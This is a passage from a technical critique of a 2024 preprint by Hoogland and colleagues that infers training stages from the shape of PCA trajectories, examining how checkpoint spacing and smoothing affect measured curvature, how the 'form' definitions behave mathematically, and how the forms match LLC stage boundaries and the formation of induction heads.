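If each recorded score has an independent random error of typical size e, the error in y′ is about 0.7e/h and the error in y″ is about 2.4e/h², so halving the spacing h quadruples the error in y″. Curvature depends on second derivatives, and Mokhtarian and Mackworth (1989) warn in *A Theory of Multi-Scale, Curvature-Based Shape Representation for Planar Curves* that computing it from a noisy curve is error-prone. The formula for curvature divides by a power of the speed, so the estimate is least reliable where the curve nearly stops, which is where someone might suspect a cusp. If the speed falls to a tenth, the same error in y″ causes a hundred times the error in curvature.

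Wider spacing reduces this error but makes bends look sharper. If checkpoints on the parabola (t, 1 − t²) are spaced h apart in t, with one at the top, and joined by straight lines, the drawn path turns by 2 arctan(h) at the top. That angle is 90° for h = 1, 53° for h = 0.5 and 11° for h = 0.1. A true corner would turn by the same angle at every spacing. Olsson and colleagues used few checkpoints, and Hoogland and colleagues think this explains why a sharp point in the Olsson plots appears as a vertex in their own.

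Sparse checkpoints can also hide a feature. If the twisted cubic's loop, (t², t³ − 0.1t), has checkpoints at t = −0.95, −0.32, 0.32 and 0.95, the middle two are at the same point, and the drawn path has a 93° corner there instead of a loop.

### Logarithmic spacing

Networks often change fastest early in training, so researchers commonly save more checkpoints then. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of their regression model over 500,000 steps using 100 evenly spaced checkpoints and 90 logarithmically spaced ones. If the logarithmically spaced checkpoints ran from step 1 to the end, each would come about 16% later than the one before. The gap would be 160 steps at step 1,000 and 16,000 at step 100,000, so a gradual turn late in training could easily look like a corner. For the PC plots, they instead used 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints, one every 100 steps.

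Logarithmic spacing also changes the components, because the covariance matrix gives every checkpoint equal weight. About half of those 90 checkpoints would fall in the first 1,000 steps, so 0.2% of the run would have about half the weight in PCA. In a random walk of 500,000 steps, PC2 turns at step 250,000 with evenly spaced checkpoints, but near step 115,000 when the same walk is sampled logarithmically from step 50 onwards.

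Carroll and colleagues combined evenly and logarithmically spaced checkpoints, which still gives early training extra weight. Weighting each checkpoint by the number of steps it represents would remove the imbalance, but it wouldn't restore detail lost in the wide gaps between checkpoints.

The LLC boundaries used to check the curve have similar problems. According to *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, their positions depend on four choices:

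- the intervals between checkpoints
- the amount of smoothing
- whether to take the slope against t or log t
- how close to zero a slope must be to count as a plateau

Measuring the slope against log t instead of t multiplies it by t, which leaves exact plateaus where they are but changes which near-plateaus qualify. When Hoogland and colleagues loosened the threshold for the regression model, they found four more candidate boundaries, at 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000 steps. With more boundaries, a bend is more likely to fall near one by chance.

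### How smoothing rounds a corner

With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the smoothed score is

Y(t) = ∫ y(v) · exp(−(t − v)²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)) dv.

The smoothing width σ sets how far the average extends. Smoothing makes curvature much easier to estimate, but it also changes the shape of the curve. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, doubling σ cuts the error in the second derivative by a factor of about 5.7.

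Consider a path with a right-angle corner, (t, |t|). Smoothing leaves the first coordinate as t. The second coordinate has these derivatives:

Y′(t) = erf(t/(σ√2))

Y″(t) = √(2/π) · exp(−t²/2σ²) / σ.

Here erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. At t = 0, the velocity is (1, 0), so the curvature equals Y″(0), which is about 0.8/σ. The curvature is largest there, so the corner has become a vertex, and its osculating circle has a radius of about 1.25σ. This radius comes entirely from the smoothing, since the original corner had none.

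If the original bend was already rounded, with the shape that Gaussian smoothing of width w would give the corner, then smoothing it again with width σ has the same effect as smoothing the corner once with width √(w² + σ²). The measured radius is therefore 1.25√(w² + σ²).

| Original bend | Radius at σ = 1 | Radius at σ = 2 | Radius at σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp corner (w = 0) | 1.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
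| Slightly rounded (w = 1) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Broad bend (w = 5) | 6.4 | 6.7 | 8.0 |

If the radius of curvature doubles when σ doubles, it mostly reflects the smoothing, but if it barely changes, it is a property of the original curve. For example, smoothing the parabola (t, 1 − t²) gives (t, 1 − σ² − t²), which is lower but has exactly the same shape, so its radius doesn't change at all.

The radius also depends on speed. If the point moves c times as fast through the same corner, the smoothed radius is 1.25cσ, so two equally sharp corners can produce circles of very different sizes.

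Smoothing can also put a vertex where the original path was straight. Two gentle corners of equal size that turn in the same direction merge into one vertex, halfway between them, if they are less than 2σ apart.

### From a loop to a cusp to a bend

Smoothing doesn't always make a curve look less sharp. It replaces t² with t² + σ² and t³ with t³ + 3σ²t, so the loop (t², t³ − 0.1t) becomes

(t² + σ², t³ + (3σ² − 0.1)t).

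| σ | Shape | Width of loop | Inflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | loop | 0.10 | none |
| 0.10 | smaller loop | 0.07 | none |
| 0.18 | ordinary cusp | 0 | none |
| 0.30 | rounded turn | no loop | t = −0.24 and t = 0.24 |

The cusp appears only when 3σ² = 0.1, or σ ≈ 0.18. At that value, the smoothed curve has a point where both scores have zero velocity, although the original curve never stops. Smoothing an ordinary cusp by any amount turns it into a rounded bend.

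Computer vision researchers studied the smoothing of curves as a way to recognise shapes. In *Scale-Based Description and Recognition of Planar Curves and Two-Dimensional Shapes*, Mokhtarian and Mackworth (1986) smoothed a curve by increasing amounts and recorded where its curvature was zero at each smoothing width. The resulting diagram, later called the curvature scale space image, shows how much smoothing it takes to remove each inflection.

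Mokhtarian and Mackworth later proved that the sequence in the table is typical. If the coordinates are polynomials and smoothing produces a cusp, the curve crosses itself near that point with slightly less smoothing and has two new inflections there with slightly more. To prove this, they approximated the curve near the cusp by the lowest powers of t in its coordinates, then slightly decreased or increased the smoothing. They also showed that if the curve has no singular points at any smoothing width, no new inflections appear.

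Ordinary smoothing can even make a curve cross itself when the original did not. Mokhtarian and Mackworth proved that a variant avoids this by smoothing the curve a tiny amount, re-spacing its points at equal distances along the curve, and repeating. The variant also handled uneven noise better. When they added noise to the lower half of an outline of Africa, the variant's inflection diagrams for the noisy and clean outlines matched closely, while those from ordinary smoothing no longer matched well.

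Hoogland and colleagues smooth each score against training time, so the guarantee about crossings doesn't apply to their curves. Noise and speed can also vary a lot over a training run, so relying on a single smoothing width is risky.

### The widths used in the 2024 preprint

Hoogland and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation rose from 50 at the start of training to 160 at step 30,000 for the language model. For the regression model, it rose from 15 in the first stage to 60 halfway through the second. They don't state the units, but the widths are almost certainly in checkpoints. The regression checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so a kernel 15 steps wide would give neighbouring checkpoints almost no weight and do no smoothing. If so, the regression model's kernel widths were 1,500 to 6,000 steps.

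The smoothing widths for the language model are less certain, because Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps but used only every tenth one for most of their analysis. The widths would be 500 to 1,600 steps if they smoothed over all the checkpoints, or 5,000 to 16,000 steps if they used every tenth. The smaller figures are more likely, because the larger ones would blur whole stages together.

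We can compare these widths with how long each feature lasted. Hoogland and colleagues give each one a range of influence, the period in which the trajectory seems to orbit a fixed point. The table assumes that the language model's width rose evenly and that the regression model's width stayed at 6,000 steps after reaching it.

| Model | Feature at step | Range of influence | Smoothing width | Range divided by width |
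|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 3,500 steps | about 760 steps | 4.6 |
| Language | 17,700 | 7,500 steps | about 1,150 steps | 6.5 |
| Regression | 2,500 | 800 steps | at least 1,500 steps | 0.5 or less |
| Regression | 34,500 | 10,000 steps | 6,000 steps | 1.7 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 35,000 steps | 6,000 steps | 5.8 |
| Regression | 168,900 | 40,000 steps | 6,000 steps | 6.7 |

Four of the six features last several times as long as the smoothing width, so smoothing alone probably doesn't explain them. The regression feature at step 2,500 is much weaker. The smoothing kernel is wider than both the feature and the first stage, which lasts 1,000 steps. At step 1,000, a quarter of the kernel's weight would fall before training began, so the result depends partly on how the software fills in the missing values.

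The feature at step 34,500 includes the reported cusp in the plot of PC1 against PC2. Smoothing rounds off true cusps, so a sharp point that remains after smoothing probably came from a loop that had shrunk almost to nothing or from a path that nearly retraced itself. The unsmoothed scores could show which of these occurred.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their features could be smoothing artefacts, and give three reasons for thinking they are real. They require each feature to appear in every PC plot, and they check that the scores satisfy several equations that a real feature would imply. They also plot, without smoothing, the squared distance from the network's outputs to the point that the trajectory seems to orbit. They report that this plot has a flat bottom around each feature, as it should if the trajectory is in orbit.

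The distance plot is the best of these arguments against a corner that the kernel has rounded. For the smoothed corner (t, |t|), the osculating circle has its centre at about (0, 2.05σ). The squared distance from the unsmoothed path to that centre is

2t² − 4.1σ|t| + 4.2σ².

This is W-shaped, with a sharp peak at t = 0 and a minimum about one σ away on either side. A flat bottom wider than that is evidence that the original path was curved. The centre's location still comes from the smoothed curve, but an artificial circle would fit the raw data badly.

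Requiring a feature to appear in every plot helps less here, because Hoogland and colleagues smooth every score with the same kernel. A corner in the trajectory can therefore become a vertex in several plots at about the same time. The requirement still helps against noise that affects only one score.

### Slowing caused by the learning rate

The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, can slow the trajectory without changing what the network is learning. In gradient flow with a varying learning rate η(t), the weights follow

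θ′ = −η(t)∇L(θ).

Changing η changes how fast the weights move along their path, but not the path itself. If Γ(s) is the path in a PC plot when η = 1, and s(t) is the total learning rate accumulated by time t, the actual motion is γ(t) = Γ(s(t)). Its derivatives are

γ′ = ηΓ′ and γ″ = η²Γ″ + η′Γ′.

Suppose η falls smoothly to zero and rises again, like t² near t = 0. Then η and η′ are zero at that moment, so γ′ and γ″ are too. Like the straight line with a pause, this motion meets the 2024 definition of a cusp but has no ordinary cusp. Every score slows at the same time, so checking all the PC plots wouldn't reveal the cause.

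A low learning rate also makes smoothed corners look tighter because it slows the trajectory, and the radius of a smoothed corner is proportional to speed. A corner passed at a tenth of the speed has a tenth of the radius.

Unlike gradient flow, real training uses a random batch of data at each step, which makes the weights jitter. Lowering the learning rate reduces this jitter and lets the weights settle, which can change the direction in which the outputs move as well as their speed. Such a turn would be a real change in the outputs, but the learning rate schedule would determine when it happened.

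The learning rate probably doesn't explain the features in the 2024 preprint. Hoogland and colleagues kept it constant at 0.001 for the language model. For the regression model, it rose linearly to 0.003 at step 250,000 and then fell linearly. All four regression features occurred while it was rising, so a falling learning rate can't have slowed the trajectory there. If a random walk's step size followed the same schedule, starting from zero, PC2 would turn at 50% of the run and PC3 at about 40% and 60%. The regression features all come earlier, the last at 34%. Features in the second half of that run would need more care, since the falling learning rate could produce a near-stop in every score.

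## Forms: features that appear in every projection at once

A bend in one PC plot can come from the angle of projection, from PCA or from smoothing, so Hoogland and colleagues rely only on forms. A form has to appear in all three plots at the same time, with the same centre. This is the strongest case for reading stages from the shape of the curve, since a bend created by one projection would seldom have a match in the other two. But Hoogland and colleagues define a form in two ways. Applied exactly, the first definition holds only where the trajectory stops, and the second holds at almost every moment of training.

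### From three plots to one point

Let γ(t) = (γ₁(t), γ₂(t), γ₃(t)) be the smoothed trajectory in the space of the first three principal components. It gives three plots: PC1 against PC2, PC1 against PC3, and PC2 against PC3. A form is a time t₀ and a point f* = (q₁, q₂, q₃). In each plot, the projection of f* must be either a cusp or the centre of the osculating circle at a vertex.

Like a checkpoint, f* assigns a value to every recorded output, but there may be no network that produces those values. The idea is that the trajectory briefly orbits f*, without necessarily passing through it.

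To find forms, Hoogland and colleagues look for vertices or cusps that occur at the same time in every plot, then check that the centres agree. The PC1–PC2 plot gives values for q₁ and q₂, the PC1–PC3 plot gives q₁ and q₃, and the PC2–PC3 plot gives q₂ and q₃, so three unknowns have to fit six measurements. They used this method to find the two language forms and four regression forms discussed earlier.

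Their Lemma B.4 links the plots to the three-dimensional curve. For each score, let

gₖ(t) = (γₖ(t) − qₖ)².

In the plot of PCᵢ against PCⱼ, the squared distance from f* is gᵢ + gⱼ. A vertex centred on f* has contact of order at least 4 with its circle, so the first three derivatives of gᵢ + gⱼ vanish at t₀. Adding the three plots together gives

(g₁ + g₂) + (g₁ + g₃) + (g₂ + g₃) = 2(g₁ + g₂ + g₃).

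The sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ is ‖γ(t) − f*‖², the squared distance from f* in three dimensions. Its first three derivatives must also vanish, so the trajectory has contact of order at least 4 with a sphere centred on f*. In an appendix, Hoogland and colleagues define a form by this contact with a sphere and call the squared distance the form potential. Near t₀ the potential is typically approximately a constant plus a multiple of (t − t₀)⁴, so its graph has a flatter bottom than an ordinary minimum.

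A flat stretch in the form potential generalises a plateau in the loss. If the loss is the squared error on the recorded inputs, distance is measured in the full output space, and f* is the list of correct outputs, then the form potential is the loss itself. With any other f*, the distance to f* can level off while the loss keeps falling. The form potential would therefore suit models like theirs, in which many of the stages are not visible in the loss curve.

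### The heuristic model

Hoogland and colleagues offer a toy model of how a form might arise. Suppose that for some subset J of the inputs there is a heuristic, a rough solution that the network can learn quickly but that isn't optimal. Let f* be the heuristic's outputs, f_true the correct outputs, and f_w the outputs of a network with weights w. The gradient of the squared error on J splits into two parts:

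2⟨f_w − f*, ∇f_w⟩ + 2⟨f* − f_true, ∇f_w⟩,

where the angle brackets sum products over the inputs in J. Following the first part downhill takes the network towards the heuristic. The second part represents the pull from the heuristic to the correct answer. Hoogland and colleagues define a heuristic by requiring the first part to be much larger than the second, and then neglect the second. The gradient of the whole loss is then approximately the gradient of E + S, where E is the squared distance to the heuristic on J and S is the squared error on all the other inputs.

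The argument then has three steps:

1. The network reduces E quickly and S slowly.
2. At time t₀, E reaches a minimum because the network has gained all it can from the heuristic. S keeps falling, so the loss does too, and neither the weights nor the outputs stop changing.
3. The first three derivatives of E vanish at that minimum. On the inputs in J, the trajectory therefore has contact of order 4 with a sphere around the heuristic, which makes the heuristic a form.

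Step 3 is an extra assumption, and it doesn't follow from the first two steps. To see what happens without it, take a network with three outputs, a, b and c, which all start at 0 and should all reach 1. The first two belong to J, and the heuristic is a = 1, b = 0. Suppose the network learns them at very different rates:

a = 1 − e^(−t), b = 1 − e^(−0.01t), c = 1 − e^(−0.1t).

The squared distance to the heuristic is

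E = (1 − a)² + b² = e^(−2t) + (1 − e^(−0.01t))².

E falls from 1 to a minimum of 0.0019 at t = 3.95, and stays below 0.02 from about t = 2 to t = 15. Over the same period, the total squared error falls from 1.65 to 0.79. A graph of E would look flat-bottomed, and the start of the flat stretch would mark a real change, when the network has nearly finished learning a and has barely begun learning b. But the second derivative of E at the minimum is 0.0017, small but not zero, so the minimum is an ordinary quadratic one. This example therefore has a heuristic and a change of stage but no exact form.

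The approximation also fails at the time that matters. Suppose a = u₁ and b = u₂/10, where u₁ and u₂ are weights. Gradient flow on half the squared error then gives the rates above. At the start, the part of the gradient that leads to the heuristic is ten times as large as the part that leads from the heuristic to the correct answer, but by t = 3.95 it is only a fifth as large. Other networks probably have the same problem, because f_w − f* shrinks as the network learns the heuristic while f* − f_true stays the same.

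The two experiments don't exactly match the toy model's assumptions. The language model was trained to minimise cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability it gave to the correct next token, rather than squared error. The regression trajectory records 80 numbers for each input sequence, but only 8 of them are predictions that count towards the loss. The other 72 come from parts of the output that aren't used in training, so they have no correct values, and changes in them needn't reflect any learning of the task. The toy model therefore suggests how an approximate form might arise but doesn't show that the observed ones arose this way.

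### The plot-by-plot definition applies only to stops

Lemma B.4 adds the conditions from the three plots. Combining them differently isolates a single score:

2g₁ = (g₁ + g₂) + (g₁ + g₃) − (g₂ + g₃).

The first three derivatives of every bracket vanish at t₀, so those of g₁ vanish too. The same argument works for g₂ and g₃. Hoogland and colleagues derive this themselves and write out three equations that each score must satisfy at t₀:

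1. (γₖ − qₖ)γₖ′ = 0
2. γₖ′² + (γₖ − qₖ)γₖ″ = 0
3. 3γₖ′γₖ″ + (γₖ − qₖ)γₖ‴ = 0

They then examine only the first equation, which allows either a critical point of the score, γₖ′ = 0, or a score equal to qₖ. But if γₖ = qₖ, the second equation becomes γₖ′² = 0, so the score's velocity is zero in both cases. This holds for all three scores, so γ′(t₀) = 0 and the trajectory stops.

Conversely, if the trajectory stops at t₀, we can take f* to be the point where it stops. Each γₖ − qₖ then starts with a term in (t − t₀)² or higher, so each gₖ starts with a term in (t − t₀)⁴ or higher, and all the equations hold. This uses the corrected version of Lemma B.3, under which an ordinary cusp counts as a limiting case of a vertex. An exact form is therefore the same thing as a stop in the three plotted components.

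Hoogland and colleagues introduced forms to avoid relying on stops, which they didn't find in either experiment. In their account, a form acts like a critical point for only part of the data. But if the trajectory never stops, none of their six features is an exact form.

The regression feature at step 34,500 shows the conflict. It is reported as a cusp in the PC1–PC2 plot and as a vertex in the other two. Since f* must lie on the cusp, q₁ = γ₁ and q₂ = γ₂. PC1 has momentarily stopped changing at the cusp, so in the PC1–PC3 plot the point is moving parallel to the PC3 axis. The centre of its osculating circle must then have the same PC3 value as the point and lie at a distance |γ₁ − q₁| from it. This distance is zero, so the circle has zero radius and the curve can't have a smooth vertex there. The centres in the three plots can therefore agree only approximately.

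A curve can have vertices in all three plots at once without stopping, as long as the centres differ. For example, the curve

(t, t + t²/2 + t³/4, t + t² + t³)

has a vertex in each plot at t = 0, where its speed is √3. The PC1–PC2 plot puts q₁ at −2, but the PC1–PC3 plot puts it at −1. The two values for q₂ are 2 and −2. Requiring the vertices to share a centre is what forces the curve to stop.

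The requirement rules out even a perfectly circular orbit. Suppose the trajectory moves at constant speed around a circle of radius r centred on f*, and the circle is tilted equally towards all three axes. Each plot then shows an ellipse centred on f*, with vertices at the ends of its axes. The osculating circles at the ends of the long axis are centred 0.67r from f*, and those at the ends of the short axis are centred 1.15r from f*, so the plot-by-plot definition never detects f*.

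### The sphere definition applies almost everywhere

The definition in the appendix asks only for contact of order 4 with a sphere in three dimensions. It is much weaker, because adding the three plots together replaces three equations for each derivative with one. Let P = f* − γ(t₀) be the arrow from the trajectory to the centre. Setting the first three derivatives of the squared distance to zero gives

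P·γ′ = 0

P·γ″ = |γ′|²

P·γ‴ = 3γ′·γ″,

with all the derivatives taken at t₀. These are three linear equations in the three coordinates of P. They have exactly one solution whenever γ′, γ″ and γ‴ don't all lie in the same plane. This is the case at any moving point where the curve has nonzero torsion, which measures how fast it twists out of its current plane. At almost any time on a twisted trajectory, we can therefore solve for an f* that meets the definition. This f* is the centre of the osculating sphere, the three-dimensional counterpart of the osculating circle.

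The helix (cos t, sin t, t) is a good test because all its points are alike. At t = 0,

γ′ = (0, 1, 1), γ″ = (−1, 0, 0), γ‴ = (0, −1, 0).

The solution is P = (−2, 0, 0). The helix is at (1, 0, 0) at that time, so the centre is (−1, 0, 0). The squared distance from the helix to this centre is

(cos t + 1)² + sin²t + t² = 2 + 2 cos t + t² = 4 + t⁴/12 − …

Between t = −1 and t = 1, the point travels 2.8 units while its distance from the centre changes by only 1%. The helix therefore has a form at t = 0 by the appendix definition. For any other time s, the centre (−cos s, −sin s, s) gives the same flat-bottomed distance curve, with t − s in place of t. So the helix has a form at every moment, although no moment on it is special.

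The definition uses the wrong order of contact for the number of dimensions. Uribe-Vargas, in *On Vertices, Focal Curvatures and Differential Geometry of Space Curves*, explains that a curve in n dimensions has contact of order n + 1 with its osculating sphere at an ordinary point, and of order at least n + 2 at a vertex. Order 4 therefore identifies vertices in a plane, but in the space of three principal components ordinary points already have order 4, and a vertex requires at least order 5.

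In three dimensions, Uribe-Vargas gives a condition for a vertex at a point with nonzero torsion:

(R′/τ)′ + Rτ = 0,

where R is the radius of curvature, τ is the torsion, and the derivatives are with respect to distance along the curve. This is one equation in one unknown, so it usually holds only at isolated points. The helix has R = 2 and τ = 1/2 everywhere. The left side is therefore always 1, and the helix has no vertices.

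The absolute value of the left side is the speed at which the centre of the osculating sphere moves, relative to the speed of the curve. At a vertex, the centre stops, just as the centre of the osculating circle stops at a vertex of a plane curve. On the helix, the centre moves as fast as the curve does, so the curve has no fixed point to orbit.

For comparison, the curve (t, t² + t⁴, t³) has a true vertex at t = 0. Its squared distance from (0, 1/2, 0) is 1/4 + 3t⁶ + t⁸, so the first five derivatives of the squared distance are zero at t = 0.

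The sphere definition is weaker still when distance is measured in the full output space. Hoogland and colleagues recorded 10,000 logits for the language model, each from a different text. In that space, order-4 contact gives three equations for the 10,000 unknown coordinates of the sphere's centre. As long as the trajectory's first three derivatives are linearly independent, the suitable centres at each moment form a 9,997-dimensional family.

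It is also hard to tell from a graph whether a flat bottom is quartic. If we measure the helix's distance from (−0.9, 0, 0) instead of (−1, 0, 0), the squared distance becomes 3.61 + 0.1t² + 0.075t⁴ near t = 0, which has an ordinary quadratic minimum, with contact of order 2. But the distance changes by only 2.4% between t = 0 and t = 1, so the graph would still look flat near the bottom.

### The consistency checks

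Hoogland and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that their forms are genuine. For the first, they exclude the scores that have a critical point near the form and compare each remaining score with the matching coordinate of f*. The two must be equal under the first of the three equations.

| Model | Form at step | Score | Value on the trajectory | Coordinate of f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 34,500 | PC3 | 45 | 45 |
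| Regression | 106,100 | PC1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression | 168,900 | PC2 | 68 | 63 |
| Language | 7,000 | PC1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language | 17,700 | PC2 | 33 | 33 |

They give no comparison or coordinates for the regression form at step 2,500, so it's unclear whether all its scores had critical points or whether they didn't check.

The differences look small. The plotted values of PC1 in the language model run from about −100 to 300, so a gap of 10 is 2.5% of the range. Hoogland and colleagues argue that the forms tightly constrain the curve because they fix where its scores turn and some of the values those scores take. But they used the same curve to locate the forms, and the turning points of almost any smooth curve largely determine its shape.

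The checks also test very little. The first equation only requires the centre to lie on the normal to the curve in every plot. Any set of circles that are tangent to the curve and share a centre would satisfy it, even if none of them was an osculating circle and the curve had no vertices.

The second equation is harder to satisfy. No score in the table has a critical point nearby, so none of their velocities should be zero. The second equation therefore fails wherever the score equals qₖ, as in the first and last rows, and the first equation fails wherever it doesn't. This makes the match of 45 and 45 evidence against an exact form at step 34,500. To show that the second equation holds approximately, Hoogland and colleagues would need to report the velocities and accelerations and say how large an error they would accept.

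The language form at step 17,700 has another problem. In the PC1–PC2 plot, the trajectory is at (−31, 33) and f* is at (−21, 33), so the PC1 gap of 10 is the full radius of a circle around f* through the trajectory. If we treat that gap as close enough to zero, we treat the whole circle as a point. Otherwise, the circle can be tangent to the curve only if PC1 has stopped changing, and Hoogland and colleagues don't count PC1 among the scores with a nearby critical point.

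The second kind of evidence is a flat bottom in the unsmoothed form potential, which they say is evidence for a form by definition, whatever the PC plots look like. They leave out the regression form at step 2,500, which would fall at the far left of the graph.

The point f* was found from the plots and not chosen to make the potential flat, so a flat bottom is some evidence that f* is near the centre of an osculating sphere. But it doesn't show that t₀ is an unusual moment, because a twisted trajectory would have a flat-bottomed potential around a suitable centre at almost any other time. Plotting the same graph for centres fitted at times with no reported form would help show whether t₀ is unusual.

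At step 34,500, a flat bottom may simply mean that the outputs were barely moving. The point f* is close to the trajectory at that step, since it lands on the cusp in one plot and its third coordinate matches PC3. The squared distance from a curve to one of its own points grows as the speed squared times (t − t₀)², so a long flat bottom around such a point would imply a very low speed. The form would then be a near-stop rather than an orbit.

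### What an approximate form could mean

The companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, describes the study of forms as "still in its early days" and says it needs many more sanity checks. The exact definitions fail, but the six features could still be meaningful, since real trajectories are noisy and few geometric conditions hold exactly on them. An approximate form could be useful if it identified something rare elsewhere on the trajectory.

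One candidate is a near-coincidence of turning points. The first equation requires every score either to turn or to equal its coordinate of f*, so a search for common centres is more likely to pick out times when several scores turn close together. In four of the five forms with coordinates, Hoogland and colleagues found critical points nearby in two of the three scores. Two scores rarely turn at the same time on a typical curve, so a close coincidence deserves an explanation. The times of the turning points and the gaps between them would be enough to describe it, without a centre or an osculating circle.

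Another possibility is an unusually long orbit. To tell an orbit from a near-stop, we can divide the distance travelled during the flat period by the distance from f*. On the helix between t = −1 and t = 1, this ratio is about 1.4. During a near-stop, it would be much closer to zero, unless f* was very near the trajectory. We can then check whether the trajectory stays at a nearly constant distance from f* for longer than it does from centres fitted at other times. A long orbit that passed this test would resemble a true three-dimensional vertex, whether or not the centres in the three plots agreed.

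The heuristic model suggests a third meaning, which depends less on geometry. If a network exhausts a heuristic, its outputs on the relevant inputs should first approach the heuristic's outputs, then move away from them as the network learns something better. Hoogland and colleagues interpret both language forms, but only after inferring f* from the curve. A researcher could instead start by writing down the heuristic and the inputs it applies to, then measure the network's distance from it at every checkpoint. In the three-output example, that distance has a clear minimum at t = 3.95, which can be found without PCA or a quartic minimum.

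## What projected features matched in trained transformers

Most attempts to match bends in PC plots to changes in a transformer check only whether the curve turns at about the same training step where some other measurement changes. A later experiment gave much better evidence by also checking which solution the network's outputs were approaching when the curve turned.

### The turn near the formation of induction heads

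In 2022, Olsson and colleagues recorded language models' losses on individual tokens throughout training. They applied PCA to these losses and found that the resulting training trajectory turned sharply at about the time induction heads formed. The turn appeared in models with up to 13 billion weights.

The same turn appearing at many model sizes doesn't show that induction heads caused it. Induction heads form early in training, when networks change fastest, and PC2 also turns early in a random walk whose steps shrink. A turn that PCA would produce anyway could therefore fall close to when induction heads form in every model.

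Hoogland and colleagues found the same feature in a two-layer language model they trained for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens. With a checkpoint every 10 steps, the sharp point appeared as a rounded vertex at about step 7,000.

In this finer record, the turn comes slightly before the induction heads form. On 10,000 random sequences, Hoogland and colleagues measured how strongly each first-layer head attended to the previous token, and how strongly each second-layer head attended from a repeated token back to its earlier occurrence. The first-layer heads that take part in the induction circuit began to form between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The second-layer induction heads developed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and in-context learning improved over the same period. The turn therefore coincides with the point when the first half of the circuit starts to form. With only a few checkpoints,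 a reader could easily mistake this for the formation of the induction heads themselves.

A one-layer model would have been a useful control, since it can't form an induction circuit, which needs two layers. If its curve also had a vertex near step 7,000, the circuit couldn't be the explanation for it. Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model and tracked its loss, its LLC and several measures of behaviour, but they don't report a PC plot for it.

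The two studies also recorded different outputs. Olsson and colleagues used losses, whereas Hoogland and colleagues used one logit from each of 10,000 texts. Adding the same number to all 5,000 logits at a position changes the recorded logit but not the model's predictions or its loss. Some of the motion in a logit trajectory may therefore be unrelated to behaviour.

### Forms against LLC boundaries

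Hoogland and colleagues compared all six of their forms, the features that appear in every PC plot at once, with the stage boundaries they had set from plateaus in the LLC. Those boundaries are at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 for the language model, and at steps 1,000, 40,000, 126,000 and 320,000 for the regression model.

| Model | Form at step | Range of influence | Nearest boundary | Timing of the form |
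|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 | 6,500 | 500 steps after |
| Language | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 | 17,000 | 700 steps after |
| Regression | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 | 1,000 | 1,500 steps after |
| Regression | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 | 40,000 | 5,500 steps before |
| Regression | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 | 126,000 | 19,900 steps before |
| Regression | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 | 126,000 | 42,900 steps after |

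They say the first five forms in the table support the boundaries listed beside them, and suggest that the last form marks a possible substage. Three boundaries, at 900, 8,500 and 320,000 steps, have no matching form.

The language model's matches are close. The regression model's are looser, and how close they are depends on how we measure the gap. In steps, the form at 2,500 is the closest of the four to a boundary. But if training time is better measured on a logarithmic scale, as Hoogland and colleagues assume when they look for LLC plateaus, then the form at 2,500, which they count as a match, is further from a boundary than the form at 168,900, which they don't. The first comes two and a half times as late as the boundary at 1,000, and the second comes only 1.3 times as late as the boundary at 126,000.

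The match also depends on whether we date a form by its vertex or by the middle of its range. A trajectory should orbit a point for about as long before the vertex as after it, but the range for the form at step 17,700 begins only 200 steps before the vertex and continues for 7,300 steps after it. The middle of that range is step 21,250, which is 4,250 steps after the nearest boundary. The middle of the range for the form at step 7,000 is step 8,250, so its nearest boundary is the one at 8,500 instead of the one at 6,500.

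Hoogland and colleagues don't estimate how often matches this close would occur by chance, but we can estimate it roughly. Both of the language model's forms fall within 700 steps of a boundary. About 11% of the 50,000-step run lies that close to one of the four boundaries, so two randomly chosen steps would both match about 1% of the time. However, apart from the form at its very start, they didn't analyse forms in the final stage, which takes up two thirds of the run. If they effectively searched only the first 18,000 steps, 31% of that period lies within 700 steps of a boundary, and the chance of two matches rises to about 10%.

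Three of the regression model's four forms fall within 20,000 steps of a boundary, but so do 37% of the first 320,000 steps. If four steps were chosen at random, at least three would fall that close about 15% of the time. These calculations use a cut-off chosen after looking at the matches, which makes the matches seem more impressive than they are. They also assume every step is equally likely, although PCA makes some times more likely than others. The dates alone probably can't show that the forms mark boundaries, especially as the forms come from a single run of each model.

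### The boundaries that the forms missed

The boundary at step 900 is among the clearest in the language model. By then the model had learned which token tends to follow which, and its predictions were 0.3 nats (a unit of prediction error) worse than the best possible predictions of this kind. The test loss had fallen by just over half of its total decrease. The one-layer model reached the same point at the same checkpoint, but no form appears there in its trajectory.

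Smoothing could explain this gap, because the smoothing kernel is probably at least 500 steps wide that early in the run. A kernel that wide would blur together most of what happened in the first thousand steps.

In the stage before the regression model's boundary at step 320,000, many normalisation-layer weights shrank to almost nothing, and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. The test loss fell by only 0.05. If the fixed list of inputs contained mostly typical examples, the model's outputs on them would barely have changed, and missing this boundary would be weak evidence about how reliable forms are.

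A looser threshold for LLC plateaus adds four boundaries to the regression run, and no form is close to any of them. The forms at 34,500, 106,100 and 168,900 now fall 68%, 57% and 46% of the way through their substages. Hoogland and colleagues say the forms support some of these substages because each form's range lies inside one. But if a form can support a boundary by being near it and a substage by being in the middle of it, a form at almost any point in training would count as support.

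### What the forms encoded

A second way to test a form, which assigns a value to every recorded output, is to examine what sort of predictions those values represent. Hoogland and colleagues did this for both language model forms by measuring how many standard deviations each value was from the average, then reading the texts where the values were most extreme.

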